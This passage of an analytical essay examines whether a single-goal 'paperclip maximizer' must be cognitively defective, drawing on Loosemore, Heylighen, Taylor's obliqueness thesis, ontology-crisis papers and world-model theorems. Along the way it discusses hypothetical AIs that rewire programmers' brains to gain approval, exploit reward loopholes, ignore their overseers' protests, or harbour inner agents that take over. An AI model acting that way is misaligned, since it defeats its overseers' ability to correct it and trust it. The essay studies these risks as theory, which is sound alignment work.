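In the discussion, Loosemore replies that the doctrine was only a label for behaviour that Yudkowsky and others had described, in which a machine sticks to the literal reading of its goal despite massive evidence that this reading makes no sense. He reports that Omohundro accepted, at a workshop, that the doctrine was implicit in the kinds of AI they had in mind. One participant suggests "value infallibility or goal infallibility" as a better name. Another distinguishes doing something stupid because you think it correct from seeing that it is stupid and being compelled to do it anyway. Loosemore says that he was trying to describe the second kind of machine, and that the people who proposed it had not thought it through.

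That answer weakens his case. A machine that wrongly thinks its plan is correct has a false belief, and false beliefs can spread, but a compelled machine needs no false belief. Loosemore denies that he calls an AI stupid merely for having values he dislikes. He says it would be stupid because its goal system would constantly produce incoherent behaviour. But an agent that steadily turns steel into paperclips is behaving coherently.

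Loosemore's argument does work against some agents. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* compares two versions of the Nanny. Programmers have told the first to bring human brain chemistry as close as possible to a state recorded in its training data. Talking about true happiness could not persuade it that it had misread its goal, though it would take advice on how to reach the recorded state. The second must do whatever its programmers say will make people happy. It may have misunderstood them, and their protests are evidence that it has. If it ignored those protests, it would be failing by its own standard, as Loosemore says.

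This also explains a dispute about safeguards. Yudkowsky thought it a good idea for an AI to check its plans with its programmers, but warned that an AI told to maximize their satisfaction might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to check first would do the rewiring before asking. He suspects Yudkowsky of tacitly assuming that efficiency overrides every other instruction. The answer depends on how the engineers build the check. If the AI's goal is to maximize approval, rewiring may be an excellent way to do it. But an AI that cannot begin any plan without approval would have to ask before rewiring anyone. Such an agent is safer, but it no longer chooses solely by what it expects to yield the most of one thing.

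Several participants complain that the reply to Loosemore assumes too much about how an AI is built. One says that whether goals stay fixed depends on the architecture. The same participant says the two camps have different ideas of what a goal is. One side thinks a goal comes with all its details, while the other thinks the AI fills in the details later by investigating or asking people. The complaint is fair. The reply answers the charge of contradiction by showing that an agent can coherently know what its makers meant and ignore it, but it doesn't show that the most capable designs would prevent what they learn from changing their goals.

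Loosemore thinks they would not. He expects a badly designed AI to notice the contradiction and rebuild itself as a "swarm relaxation intelligence", in which huge numbers of small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. No single goal statement would control such a system. He contrasts it with "canonical logical AI", which stores its knowledge as explicit propositions and derives its subgoals from a list of goals. He says that nobody has built a logical AI with general human ability, whereas the world's roughly seven billion people are all swarm intelligences.

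The count is some evidence that minds made of weak constraints are easier to produce, and the success of neural networks since 2014 favours his preferred kind of machinery. But all humans share one evolutionary history, so seven billion of them are closer to one example than to seven billion. His contrast is also mainly between kinds of machinery, and a network of weak constraints could still serve one goal unless the way such networks find what is relevant requires more than one goal.

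### The frame problem

Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, offers a reason to think that a single fixed goal damages intelligence. He starts from the frame problem, which he describes as the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might matter in a realistically complex world. An agent has to ignore nearly everything without first checking whether each thing matters.

Suppose an agent has 10 options at every step and wants to plan 20 steps ahead, which gives it 10^20 possible plans. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need about 3,200 years to get through them. Planning one step further would take ten times as long, and a computer a thousand times faster would let the agent plan only three steps further in the same time.

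Heylighen's own examples have even more possibilities. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could go in 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2000 forms. Outside games and texts, nobody can even list the options.

If a filter rules out eight of the ten options at each step before the agent starts thinking, about a million plans remain, and the same computer can check them in a thousandth of a second. The filter has to be reliable, though. One that wrongly discards the best option once in a hundred steps will keep the best 20-step plan about 82% of the time, but one that does so once in ten steps will keep it only about 12% of the time.

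### Vicarious selectors and the endless list of obstacles

Animals get their filters from what Heylighen, following the psychologist Donald Campbell, calls vicarious selectors, which are built-in mechanisms that block harmful actions before natural selection eliminates the animal. An animal spits out a bitter berry without working out whether it is poisonous. Pain makes it pull back from a thorn bush, and a cleverer animal can imagine the pain and go round the bush.

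The selectors also shape perception. Vision picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the background, so an animal never builds a neutral picture of the world before deciding what matters in it. Heylighen therefore thinks that knowledge and values cannot be separated without losing the sense of what is relevant.

A human being has an enormous number of these selectors, from hormones and the sense of balance to curiosity, fear and social norms. They act locally and often conflict, and the brain never adds them up into one score. Heylighen regards the conflict as useful. When someone approaching a promising target hears a twig crack, previously suppressed fear takes over and makes them flee. An option that looks very good by one standard usually has to meet several others too.

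He concludes that a mind that served one utility function and ignored every selector independent of it would again face the full explosion of possibilities. It would also shut out lines of thought that did not contribute directly to its score, and so be less creative even in pursuing its objective. An agent obsessed with paperclips would stay within "a very small niche application".

To illustrate this, he imagines a paperclip maximizer that sets out to eliminate everything that could get in its way, including hurricanes, rust, termites, tree roots, computer viruses, sunspots, nesting birds, meteorites and every human being alive now or in the future. It would need to consider every possible remedy for each obstacle in every possible circumstance. Remedies can also create new obstacles, so the agent would never finish its list, let alone start work. For example, replacing wood with metal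 keeps out termites but allows rust, and replacing the metal with concrete allows concrete rot.

But the list in this example is endless for everyone. People who run an ordinary paperclip factory face the same termites and sunspots. They insure the building, treat the wood, keep spare stock and deal with other problems as they come up. The number of possible plans depends on how many actions are available, and having more goals doesn't reduce it. A planner with fifty final goals has the same 10^20 plans as a planner with one, and may have to judge each in fifty ways. Loving music would help the paid agent only if it gave that agent a better way to filter plans.

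A paperclip maximizer does not have to find the best possible plan either, only the best one it has worked out. Nor would it try to remove every obstacle, since the steel used in a meteorite shield could probably make more paperclips elsewhere. It should stop planning against obstacles when further planning would lose more paperclips than it saved. It cannot calculate exactly when that happens, so it needs a rule of thumb for this too, as everyone else does.

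Heylighen also argues that nobody can write down a complete utility function, because real goals involve keeping many interacting variables within acceptable limits. This makes human wellbeing very hard to specify. A paperclip count is much easier to specify, but it is still hard to predict which actions will raise it.

He makes a related point about reward hacking, in which an AI finds a loophole that raises its measured score without doing what its designers wanted. This is bad for the designers, but if the agent wants a high measured score, exploiting the loophole is a success by its own standard and no sign of poor thinking.

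### Learning filters for one goal

The remaining claim is that good filters have to come from several independent values. Heylighen's own account contains much of the reply. He describes the selectors as stand-ins for fitness alone, so bitterness matters because poison kills. He also calls reinforcement learning, which strengthens successful responses and weakens unsuccessful ones, a form of vicarious selection. If trial and error can produce filters that serve survival and reproduction, it could presumably produce filters that serve paperclip production. A maximizer might learn to attend to smoke, rust and angry customers and to ignore birdsong, keeping each habit because it helped production. It could also have an alarm that interrupts any plan when a twig cracks.

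The analogy has the same problem as Armstrong's super-agent. Natural selection has one criterion and produced excellent filters, but in animals with many final goals. A better test would be a system that acts on the single objective itself.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, comes closer. It learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. Its only objective was the result of the game, scored as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It got no reward for capturing a queen or controlling the centre of the board. Stockfish, the conventional engine it played against, relied on searching a huge number of positions, which it judged by rules that people had written and tuned.

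AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move, based on how promising the move looks, and an estimate of how the game will end. The search spends most of its effort on promising moves and checks where they lead. Training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the moves the search favored and its estimates come closer to the actual results. The probabilities filter which moves get searched, and they came entirely from training to win, with no separate reward for pawns or penalty for losing the queen.

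DeepMind reported in 2018 that AlphaZero searched about 60,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, yet AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match. The comparison flatters AlphaZero somewhat, because its network did far more arithmetic on each position and ran on specialized chips, so it may not have used less computing power. The results still show that a system with one objective can learn to ignore nearly all possible positions and play extremely well, which it could not do if having one objective meant searching blindly.

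### Beyond the chessboard

A filter is easy to learn in chess because the board shows everything relevant, the rules determine every legal move, and each game ends in a definite result. The rules also never change, so AlphaZero could play millions of practice games using only computing time. A paperclip manufacturer has none of these advantages. It has no list of possible moves, a strike or a new tariff can suddenly change what is possible, and it may need years to find out whether building a factory was a mistake.

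Heylighen counts chess, coding and theorem proving among the well-structured problems on which more computing power helps a great deal. He says most real decisions involve people, markets or weather, where information is incomplete and extra reasoning brings diminishing returns. He cites early indications that AI agents still do much worse than humans on open-ended research questions, even with plenty of computing power.

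Those results are weak evidence about the effect of the number of goals. Today's leading AI agents run on language models, which Heylighen believes have absorbed a vast range of human values from text, though he denies that they have goals of their own. If having many values were enough for open-ended work, these agents should be good at it.

A paperclip maximizer might also get filters for the open world the way language models do. Heylighen says these models avoid the frame problem by learning from human writing which continuations are plausible. A maximizer could read the same writing and learn what experienced manufacturers watch for, much as an anthropologist can learn what matters in a village without coming to want what the villagers want. Heylighen is confident that a language model asked to design a paperclip factory would never produce a design that uses human flesh, because the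 idea is so alien to common sense. But a filter that discards ideas for that reason will also discard some that would have worked.

It is harder to say whether a filter works as well when the agent keeps it only as a means to its goal. Fear can stop a person from following a plan that looks excellent, and the person cannot simply decide not to feel it. A paperclip maximizer would heed an alarm only if it judged that doing so would lead to more paperclips, and the planner making that judgment may be the part that has gone wrong. The agent could guard against this by adopting a rule never to override certain alarms without an independent check, and Loosemore's list of the ways in which reasoning fails would give it good reason to do so. Heylighen would presumably answer that no set of rules adopted in advance can match many competing values in situations nobody foresaw. AlphaZero cannot settle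 this, because a chess program never meets a situation outside the rules of chess. A fair test would put two agents with equal resources in an open-ended environment, give one a single goal and the other many, and compare how many paperclips each makes.

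## The case that goals and beliefs cannot be fully separated

Heylighen claims that knowledge and values are entangled in any working mind, and that a good mind therefore needs many values. One can accept the first claim without the second, which gives a middle view. On this view, a paperclip maximizer need not be stupid, but its goal would change as the rest of its mind improved, because what it counted as a paperclip would depend partly on how it had come to think.

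### Neither orthogonal nor diagonal

*The Obliqueness Thesis* (Jessica Taylor, 2024) gives the fullest statement of the middle view. Taylor thinks that becoming more intelligent tends to change an agent's goals, but not in a way that leaves all agents wanting the same thing. She therefore rejects both strong orthogonality, in which an agent can become more intelligent by any amount without its goals changing at all, and what she calls the diagonality thesis, in which final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. The philosopher Nick Land had earlier written of a "diagonal" between intelligence and final goals, which Bostrom treats as two separate axes.

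Taylor argues from how each part of a mind changes as the agent reasons for longer. Belief-like parts converge, so any two agents that reason long enough will agree on whether a given number is prime. A value-like part stays the same however much the agent reasons. If every part of a mind behaved in one of these two ways, it could be divided cleanly into beliefs and goals. She thinks that real agents also have parts that change under reflection without converging, and that these can't be divided this way.

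She argues against full convergence because mathematical accounts of ideal reasoning leave some things open, including the utility function and the starting probabilities of claims that no observation could test. In the comments, she adds that agents like the paperclip maximizer seem coherent, and that anyone who thinks all goals converge should have to justify that view.

She has more to say against strong orthogonality, which she reads as a claim about the length of programs:

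code for the agent ≈ code for its intelligence + code for its goal + a constant

Taylor expects some pairs of mind and goal to need less code than the formula implies, because a goal can reuse machinery that the mind already has. A mind that works by finding analogies between algebraic structures would need little extra code for a goal about algebraic structures, and rather more for one about paperclips. This counts against the formula, but it is weak evidence of a cognitive defect, because the paid agent also needs much the same extra code to define paperclips and know what it will be paid for.

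She also argues that what an agent wants tends to change as it becomes more intelligent. Agents too limited to calculate expected utilities will often have inconsistent preferences, and a trader could exploit an agent with circular preferences by charging it a small fee for each swap around the circle. Cleverer agents tend to remove these inconsistencies. This seems right, though it mostly affects how orderly the wants are, and a muddled desire for paperclips may simply become an orderly one.

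To show that thinking can change more than this, Taylor uses logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It runs a betting market among a growing number of programs and settles the bets with a theorem prover. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, and the market may give these almost any probability, so they are not belief-like. But they are hard to identify in advance, and their probabilities keep shifting to fit those of other statements, so they are not value-like either. An agent that estimated the worth of outcomes this way would keep revising its estimates as it thought further.

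A commenter objects that the strong form already makes an exception for goals that are hard to compute. If the best way to pursue a goal depends on an unprovable statement, the goal is hard to compute for that reason. The objection looks sound for paperclips as long as the rule for counting them stays the same, because a new theorem might change the agent's estimate of a factory's output without changing what a paperclip is.

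### Trading beliefs for wants

Taylor also gives a small proof that an agent's choices do not reveal where its beliefs end and its wants begin. Suppose a paperclip maximizer thinks that steel prices are equally likely to rise or fall. A second agent thinks a rise is twice as likely as a fall, but gives each paperclip only half the usual score if prices rise. Take any action that yields A paperclips if prices rise and B if they fall:

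- The maximizer's expected score is ½A + ½B = (A + B)/2.
- The second agent's expected score is ⅔ × ½A + ⅓B = (A + B)/3.

The second agent's score is always two-thirds of the maximizer's, so both rank every action the same way. Someone who saw only their choices could not tell whether they had different beliefs and goals.

This limits what an observer can infer, but it doesn't show that prediction and desire share any mechanism. If the odds are even, the second agent's internal forecast is worse, however it acts. Taylor considers the argument weaker than the one about limited agents, but she uses it well against Yudkowsky, whose paid-agent comparison depends on the same substitution of a belief for a desire. He replaces a desire for paperclips with a belief that aliens will pay for them, and beliefs about aliens are the kind that change with further thought.

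Taylor also draws evidence from human brains and from AI designs. Brains don't seem to contain a separate store of values unaffected by language and reflection, and people change what they value after reading moral arguments. Researchers have also found a theoretical problem with designs that attach a goal to a very powerful search for good predictors. One of the programs the search finds might itself be an agent with different aims, and it could take over the system. Taylor concludes that a workable way to separate goals from beliefs, if there is one, will look quite different from the obvious one. One commenter is confident that engineers could design a defence against such takeovers, but neither the commenter nor Taylor has a design to point to.

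No one knows how much goals change with intelligence. Taylor guesses that the line on the graph lies about 3 degrees from the diagonal, though she admits she doesn't know exactly what question she is answering. A commenter suggests 60 degrees.

### What a clean split costs

Even if engineers can build a mind that keeps goals and beliefs separate, it may be inefficient. *Orthogonality is expensive* (Beren Millidge, 2023) begins with a design that keeps predictions apart from scores, as Yudkowsky's penicillin calculation does, so that anyone could replace the reward function without changing the rest.

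Many trained systems do not separate goals from beliefs. In model-free reinforcement learning, training adjusts a network until it produces good actions, or good estimates of future reward, without searching through plans. Training has in effect done the planning in advance for one reward function, and the resulting behavior may be very bad under another.

Two robots could fetch steel from a warehouse in different ways. One has a map and works out its route on every trip. The other has learned to turn left at the third aisle, which takes almost no computation. If the manager asks for copper instead, the robot with the map plans a new route, but the other still goes to the steel.

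Training can narrow the world model too. Millidge notes that a network trained from start to finish on one reward learns only what helps earn that reward, and cannot later recover what it ignored. He concludes that full separation lies at one end of a trade-off curve. A fully separated agent could take up any goal, but it would have to store information its present goal doesn't need and give up shortcuts that suit only one task. He places humans and powerful neural networks somewhere along the curve, with components that are only partly separate.

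Readers objected that the orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, which this argument does not address. In the revised version of *Orthogonality is expensive*, Millidge distinguishes orthogonality in design, where engineers can build an agent for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, where one agent can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. He calls only the second kind "expensive", and agrees that it needs a better name.

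A paperclip maximizer never changes its final goal, so it can avoid the extra computation needed to stay ready for a different one. The paid agent has to be ready to do other things once the aliens stop paying, so it would carry more unused knowledge. But the maximizer's instrumental goals do change, perhaps from buying steel one month to fighting a lawsuit the next, and habits suited only to buying steel would not help it win the lawsuit. Pursuing even one final goal in a changing world takes considerable flexibility at runtime. The paid agent needs this flexibility too, so Millidge's argument gives neither agent a clear advantage.

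### When the list of what exists changes

Learning can disturb a goal most clearly by changing the agent's ontology, the list of things that exist according to its world model. A paperclip maximizer might start with a model in which wire, paper and clips are basic objects, and a utility function that counts the clips. It then learns physics and adopts a model that contains only quantum fields. The new model makes better predictions, but it contains nothing that the old utility function can count.

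Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a similar case, in which an agent wants as much diamond as possible. Its designers define diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. They know about atoms but not nuclei, so they allow the agent to consider only universes made of indivisible atoms, where diamond is easy to count. Experiments then reveal nuclei and quantum effects, which the agent cannot believe in. The simplest explanation it can accept is that an enormous computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the agent's camera. The agent would try to make diamond in the universe outside that computer.

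This agent has a severe cognitive defect, partly because of its goal. Its designers froze the world model so that the utility function would always have something to count. The number of goals makes no difference, though, since an agent with fifty goals stated in terms of indivisible atoms would be just as deluded.

An agent can avoid the problem if its goal, like AIXI's, concerns only its own inputs, which stay in its model whatever else it learns. Any other agent that is free to improve its model must at some point translate its goal into the new model's terms. According to Arbital, this should happen long before an agent makes discoveries in physics, because a learning system may change how it represents diamonds whenever it finds a more efficient representation.

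### De Blanc's method

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposes a way to carry out the translation. He leaves the old utility function as it is and builds a map from states of the new model to states of the old one. The map can be uncertain, so a new state may correspond to one old state with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. The agent scores a new state like this:

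new score of a state = sum over old states of (probability that the new state corresponds to the old state × score of the old state)

To find the map, de Blanc looks for the pair of translations, one in each direction, that best allows each model to stand in for the other. For each action, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Translate a state of the new model into the old model.
2. Use the old model to predict what the action will do.
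3. Translate the prediction back into the new model.
4. Measure how far it differs from what the new model predicts directly.

The procedure makes the same comparison in the other direction and checks that the two models give similar predictions about what the agent will sense. It then adjusts the translations to minimize the total mismatch.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor four squares long. It can step left or right, it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to be at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, the second square with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle square almost evenly between the old second and third. Under the translated goal, the right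 end scores 1 and every other square scores 0, as most people would expect.

The result is less obvious with a different goal. If the agent had wanted to be in the third of its four squares, the same map would give the new fourth square a score of 1 and the middle square, which is third from the left, about 0.5. That goal doesn't determine whether these scores are right. Even for the original goal, de Blanc mentions a strained alternative, in which the agent stands one step short of the right end because the corridor is longer than it thought. He calls his method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models.

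### Two translations that disagree

Colthurst (2013) replies to de Blanc with an example in which the choice of translation matters. A robot thinks its world is a line with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and scores each position by its number. It then learns to see more finely and finds a hundred positions, numbered 0 to 99. One translation drops the last digit, so every position from 40 to 49 scores 4. Another divides by ten, so 49 scores 4.9.

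Suppose the robot can either go to position 49 for certain or toss a coin that will send it to 40 or 50.

| Translation | Certain 49 | Coin toss between 40 and 50 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the last digit | 4 | (4 + 5)/2 = 4.5 | Coin toss |
| Divide by ten | 4.9 | (4 + 5)/2 = 4.5 | Certain 49 |

Both translations match the old scores wherever the old model gave a definite answer. The robot makes the same predictions under either translation but acts differently. A commenter defends de Blanc by pointing out that his map is probabilistic, so the scores need not jump in steps as they do when the robot drops the last digit. That answers this example, but choosing the map still requires a rule.

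Colthurst thinks the rule for translating goals has to come from further preferences, such as a preference for smooth or simple utility functions, which designers must supply along with the goal. He adds that the evidence for a new theory often suggests how to translate the old one. Special relativity, for example, came with a rule for combining velocities. Taylor is less hopeful. She thinks some distortion is unavoidable, because a new theory seldom just adds detail to the old one, and she sees no reason to trust any particular measure of distortion. Choosing a measure seems to her more a matter of preference than of rationality.

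Paperclips raise the same difficulty. An agent that thought of wire as a basic substance would have had no reason to decide how small a paperclip could be. Once it learns about atoms, it can ask whether a clip made of a thousand iron atoms counts. The agent should invest in chemistry if such clips count, since a gram of iron is enough for about ten billion billion of them, and in steelmaking if they don't. Arbital's diamond maximizer similarly must decide whether carbon-14, with its two extra neutrons, counts as carbon.

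### Whether the paid agent has it easier

Defenders of the paperclip maximizer can reply that none of this need harm its thinking. It can accept the new physics in full and then decide what to count, just as the robot on the line knew where each choice would lead before it had settled on a score. It can also go on counting bent pieces of wire as paperclips, even though the word "paperclip" is missing from fundamental physics. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They can sensibly conclude that warmth was this motion all along and go on preferring summer to winter, rather than despair that warmth does not exist.

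The article concedes that consistency alone does not require this choice, since an agent that stopped caring about warmth would also be consistent. It also allows for harder cases, such as people who had always valued the heat of chillies and the heat of a fire as one thing, and would have to decide what to do if they learned that they were two different things.

The defenders can add that the paid agent also has to know whether a thousand-atom clip counts before it can decide between chemistry and steel. But the paid agent can ask the aliens, and their answer would settle the question. They might say, for example, that a clip has to hold two sheets of paper together. The maximizer has nobody whose answer would settle it. It could ask its programmers, but their opinion would decide the matter only if its goal already told it to defer to them. In that case, as Arbital points out, it might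 have to reinterpret "programmer" as well, after finding that its programmers are also made of quantum fields.

Taylor suggests making the comparison fairer by supposing that the payment comes in the far future, perhaps in another universe, so that a belief about it works more like a final goal. The paid agent would then have nobody to ask either. But it would still be trying to work out a fact about what the aliens will pay for, and evidence about aliens would help, whereas the maximizer may have no such fact to discover.

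The paid-agent test doesn't quite show that this is a defect, because somebody must first decide what counts as a paperclip. If the judges use the aliens' definition, a maximizer that settled on thousand-atom clips would score nothing, even though it would have done extremely well by its own definition. The problem is describing the maximizer as an agent whose goal never changes. If its original definition didn't specify a size, it may be impossible to say whether the maximizer kept its goal or replaced it by choosing one.

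Some goals may also take continual extra effort to pursue. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), an essay that builds on Taylor's, argues that a paperclip maximizer must keep translating between physics and a human-scale idea of bent wire, and could lose to rivals whose goals need no translation. The essay doesn't estimate how much effort this takes, and the paid agent would have to do the same translation. Every agent that builds factories also needs ideas missing from fundamental physics, such as "conveyor belt", so translating one more may add very little effort.

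### What the middle view predicts

If the middle view is right, having a single goal should affect an agent at particular times. Heylighen's argument implies that a single-goal agent will be poor at open-ended work in general. Taylor's implies that it could predict and plan normally for long periods, then change course when it acquired new concepts, without having made any factual mistake.

Suppose engineers build several paperclip maximizers with different architectures, give them the same definition of a paperclip and the same evidence, and let them learn until their ontologies have changed several times. If goals and beliefs separate cleanly, the agents may disagree for a while about how to make paperclips, but more thinking should lead them to agree, so the no-defect view gives no reason to expect lasting disagreement. On the middle view, they could agree about all the physics and still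 make different things, because each had filled the gaps in the definition in a way that suited its own architecture.

One such result would not refute Yudkowsky, who claims only that some design pursues the goal without added difficulty. It would count against him if engineers tried many designs and every one either drifted or avoided drifting only with great added difficulty. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* states that it would count against its own position if increasingly capable models instead kept their literal training targets through major changes of ontology.

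## What an agent with one goal has to know about the world

A paperclip maximizer has to know enough about the world to pursue its goal, whether or not that goal survives a change in its concepts. That might be very little. An agent that only ever worked in one factory could get by with a list of what to do in each situation, without knowing why any of it works. It would be helpless if the factory changed, and an agent paid to make paperclips might then do better because it had learned more while pursuing its other interests. Several papers from 2024 to 2026 prove what an agent must have learned if it performs well enough.

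Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term "world model" is still used loosely, for everything from models that predict how an environment will change to models that generate future observations and actions together. Most of the proofs use a narrow meaning. The environment is a set of states, the agent picks an action at each step, and a world model is an estimate of the transition probabilities P, the chances that a given action in a given state will lead to a given next state.

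### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent competent at enough goals must have learned these probabilities, whatever its design or training. They assume that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and that the agent can get from any state to any other.

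Someone gives the agent a goal. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. More complex goals combine these into a sequence or let the agent choose between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent's maximum failure rate, δ, limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, this agent achieves it at least 72% of the time.

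The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which half it pursues. Suppose a wire-bending machine makes a good paperclip with probability 0.3, and an observer doesn't know this. The agent must run the machine ten times, and its first action commits it to getting either at most k good clips or more than k.

- If k is 2, the chance of at most two good clips is 38%, so the agent should bet on more than two.
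- If k is 3, the chance of at most three good clips is 65%, so the agent should switch and bet on at most three.

The agent cannot influence the count, so betting is the only thing it can do well. An observer who sees a perfect agent switch at 3 can infer that the machine works between 26% and 36% of the time. The observer can build a complete world model by repeating this for every state, action and outcome, without looking inside the agent.

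More attempts narrow the estimate. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which widens it again. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is never more than this:

error in the estimate of P ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each attempt adds two subgoals and the opening bet adds one, so five attempts make a goal of depth 11. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound at that depth is √(0.5/9), or about 0.24, so the observer learns little more than that the outcome is neither very likely nor very unlikely. With fifty attempts, the depth is 101 and the bound is √(0.5/90), or about 0.07. An agent that fails far more often can reveal as much if it can handle deeper goals. With δ = 0.9, the bound falls to about 0.07 at a depth of 901.

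The bound is less useful for rare events. If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of blowing up a boiler, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.005, five times the probability. An agent could therefore meet this standard of competence and still treat the explosion as impossible. A paperclip maximizer with only one factory would have good reason to want a better estimate, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

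### What the experiment adds

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, with at most five possible outcomes for each action in each state. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. The average error was 0.171 for the least experienced agents on goals of depth 10, and 0.031 for the most experienced agents on goals of depth 200 or more. The method still worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about failure rates.

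Most of the improvement came from experience. Deeper goals cut the error only from 0.171 to 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps, but from 0.066 to 0.031 for those trained on 10,000. Ten thousand steps give an agent about 100 observations of each action in each state. If an outcome has a probability of 0.2, counting how often it occurs in 100 trials would give an average error of about 0.03, so the deeper goals seem to have recovered nearly everything these agents had learned.

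The agents in the experiment planned with an explicit world model, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model that is already there. It provides no evidence that an agent built without a world model would acquire one; that claim depends on the theorem. Richens and colleagues also say the theorem shows only that an agent's choices encode a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

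### Agents that care only about the next step

At depth 1 the theorem gives no useful bound. An agent that cares only about what happens next needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely it is. If the green button is the best choice, the agent should press it whether it works 90% of the time or 2% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that the choices of a perfect agent of this kind put no limits on the transition probabilities. In their proof, they consider environments in which every action has the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any transition probabilities.

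An agent with a narrow goal can still have a long horizon. A paperclip maximizer that counts paperclips over the lifetime of the universe has one goal and an extremely long horizon, while an agent with fifty goals might care about each only for the next second. By this result, only the agent with fifty goals could do without a world model.

But the main theorem doesn't show that the paperclip maximizer needs one, because the theorem is about agents that are competent at a great many goals. The proof in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses only some of the goals up to depth n, roughly n × the number of actions × the square of the number of states. For the 20-state environment, with fifty attempts per bet, that comes to about 100,000 goals.

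### When the agent cannot see everything

Real agents never see the whole state of the world, and many of them act partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. If the agent may randomize, the theorem requires its failure rate to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a fair coin before every bet would succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough, such as a choice between getting three good clips in a row and getting ten bad ones in a row.

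Cifuentes points out that in the extension to hidden states, goals refer to the true state of the world even if the agent can't see it, so, oddly, the agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. In his proof, an optimal agent makes its opening bet and then wanders at random until it has taken the required action often enough. It needs to know only what the bet requires. He adds that the result might fail if the agent had to hurry, and that an agent whose goals concerned only its own observations would not need to know the underlying world at all.

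Nayebi approaches hidden states differently, assuming only that the agent does well on average over a set of prediction tasks. He shows that the agent's memory must then distinguish any histories that the tasks require it to treat differently. He also notes that no such result can show that an agent must make a distinction that never affects how well it achieves its goals. This makes these results hard to apply to an agent with a single goal, since its success may depend on very few distinctions.

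### How much one goal reveals

In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much information the best policy for a goal gives about the environment. Their environment has n states and m actions. A reward function gives each state a score, and a policy assigns one action to each state. They imagine an observer who knows nothing about the transition probabilities and treats every possible set of them as equally likely. They prove that when this observer learns which policy earns the most reward over time, the observer gains exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

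With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible policies. In any environment where policy A is best, swapping the effects of the actions chosen by A and another policy B, in every state where they differ, makes B best. This pairs the environments one to one, so each policy is best in an equal share of them. (Ties are rare enough to ignore.) Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possibilities to one part in 1,048,576, or 2^20, which gives the observer 20 bits. That is two bits per state, just enough to identify the best of four actions.

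A full description of the same environment takes 10 × 4 × 9 = 360 free transition probabilities. Recording them to the nearest hundredth would take nearly 1,700 bits, so the best policy for one reward reveals just over 1% of that information.

The figure is 20 bits for any reward that differs between at least two states, whether the reward is 1 in a single state and 0 in all the others or adds up fifty different wants. By this measure, a narrow goal requires no less knowledge than a broad one. But this is partly because a choice among 1,048,576 policies can convey at most 20 bits. The measure also leaves out anything the agent knows but doesn't act on, and it is the same whether the agent worked out the best policy or its designer supplied it.

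The proof makes the strong assumptions that the agent sees the full state, has no memory, never randomizes and always acts optimally. It also assumes that relabelling the actions would not change the observer's starting beliefs, though these can be less uniform than described above. Real environments rarely have that symmetry. Doing nothing, for instance, usually leaves things much as they were, and an observer who expected this would learn less from seeing the best policy. Harwood and colleagues list agents with memory, imperfect agents and hidden states as future work.

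In a fixed and fully visible environment, an agent with a single goal can succeed while knowing very little. A robot that has learned to turn left at the third aisle may know nothing about the rest of the warehouse and still perform perfectly.

### One goal in a changing environment

That robot would fail as soon as someone moved the shelves. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, study this situation by keeping the goal fixed and varying the environment. Their agent observes some facts, makes one decision and receives a score from a fixed utility function. Beforehand, an outsider may interfere by setting some variable to a chosen value, shifting it or adding noise. The agent learns what the outsider changed but gets no chance to practise.

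Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that still decides optimally after every such change must have learned a causal model of everything that influences its score. A causal model predicts what will happen if someone interferes, as well as which things usually occur together. Rusty wire and wet umbrellas tend to turn up in a factory on the same days, but a causal model would predict that banning umbrellas won't prevent the rust.

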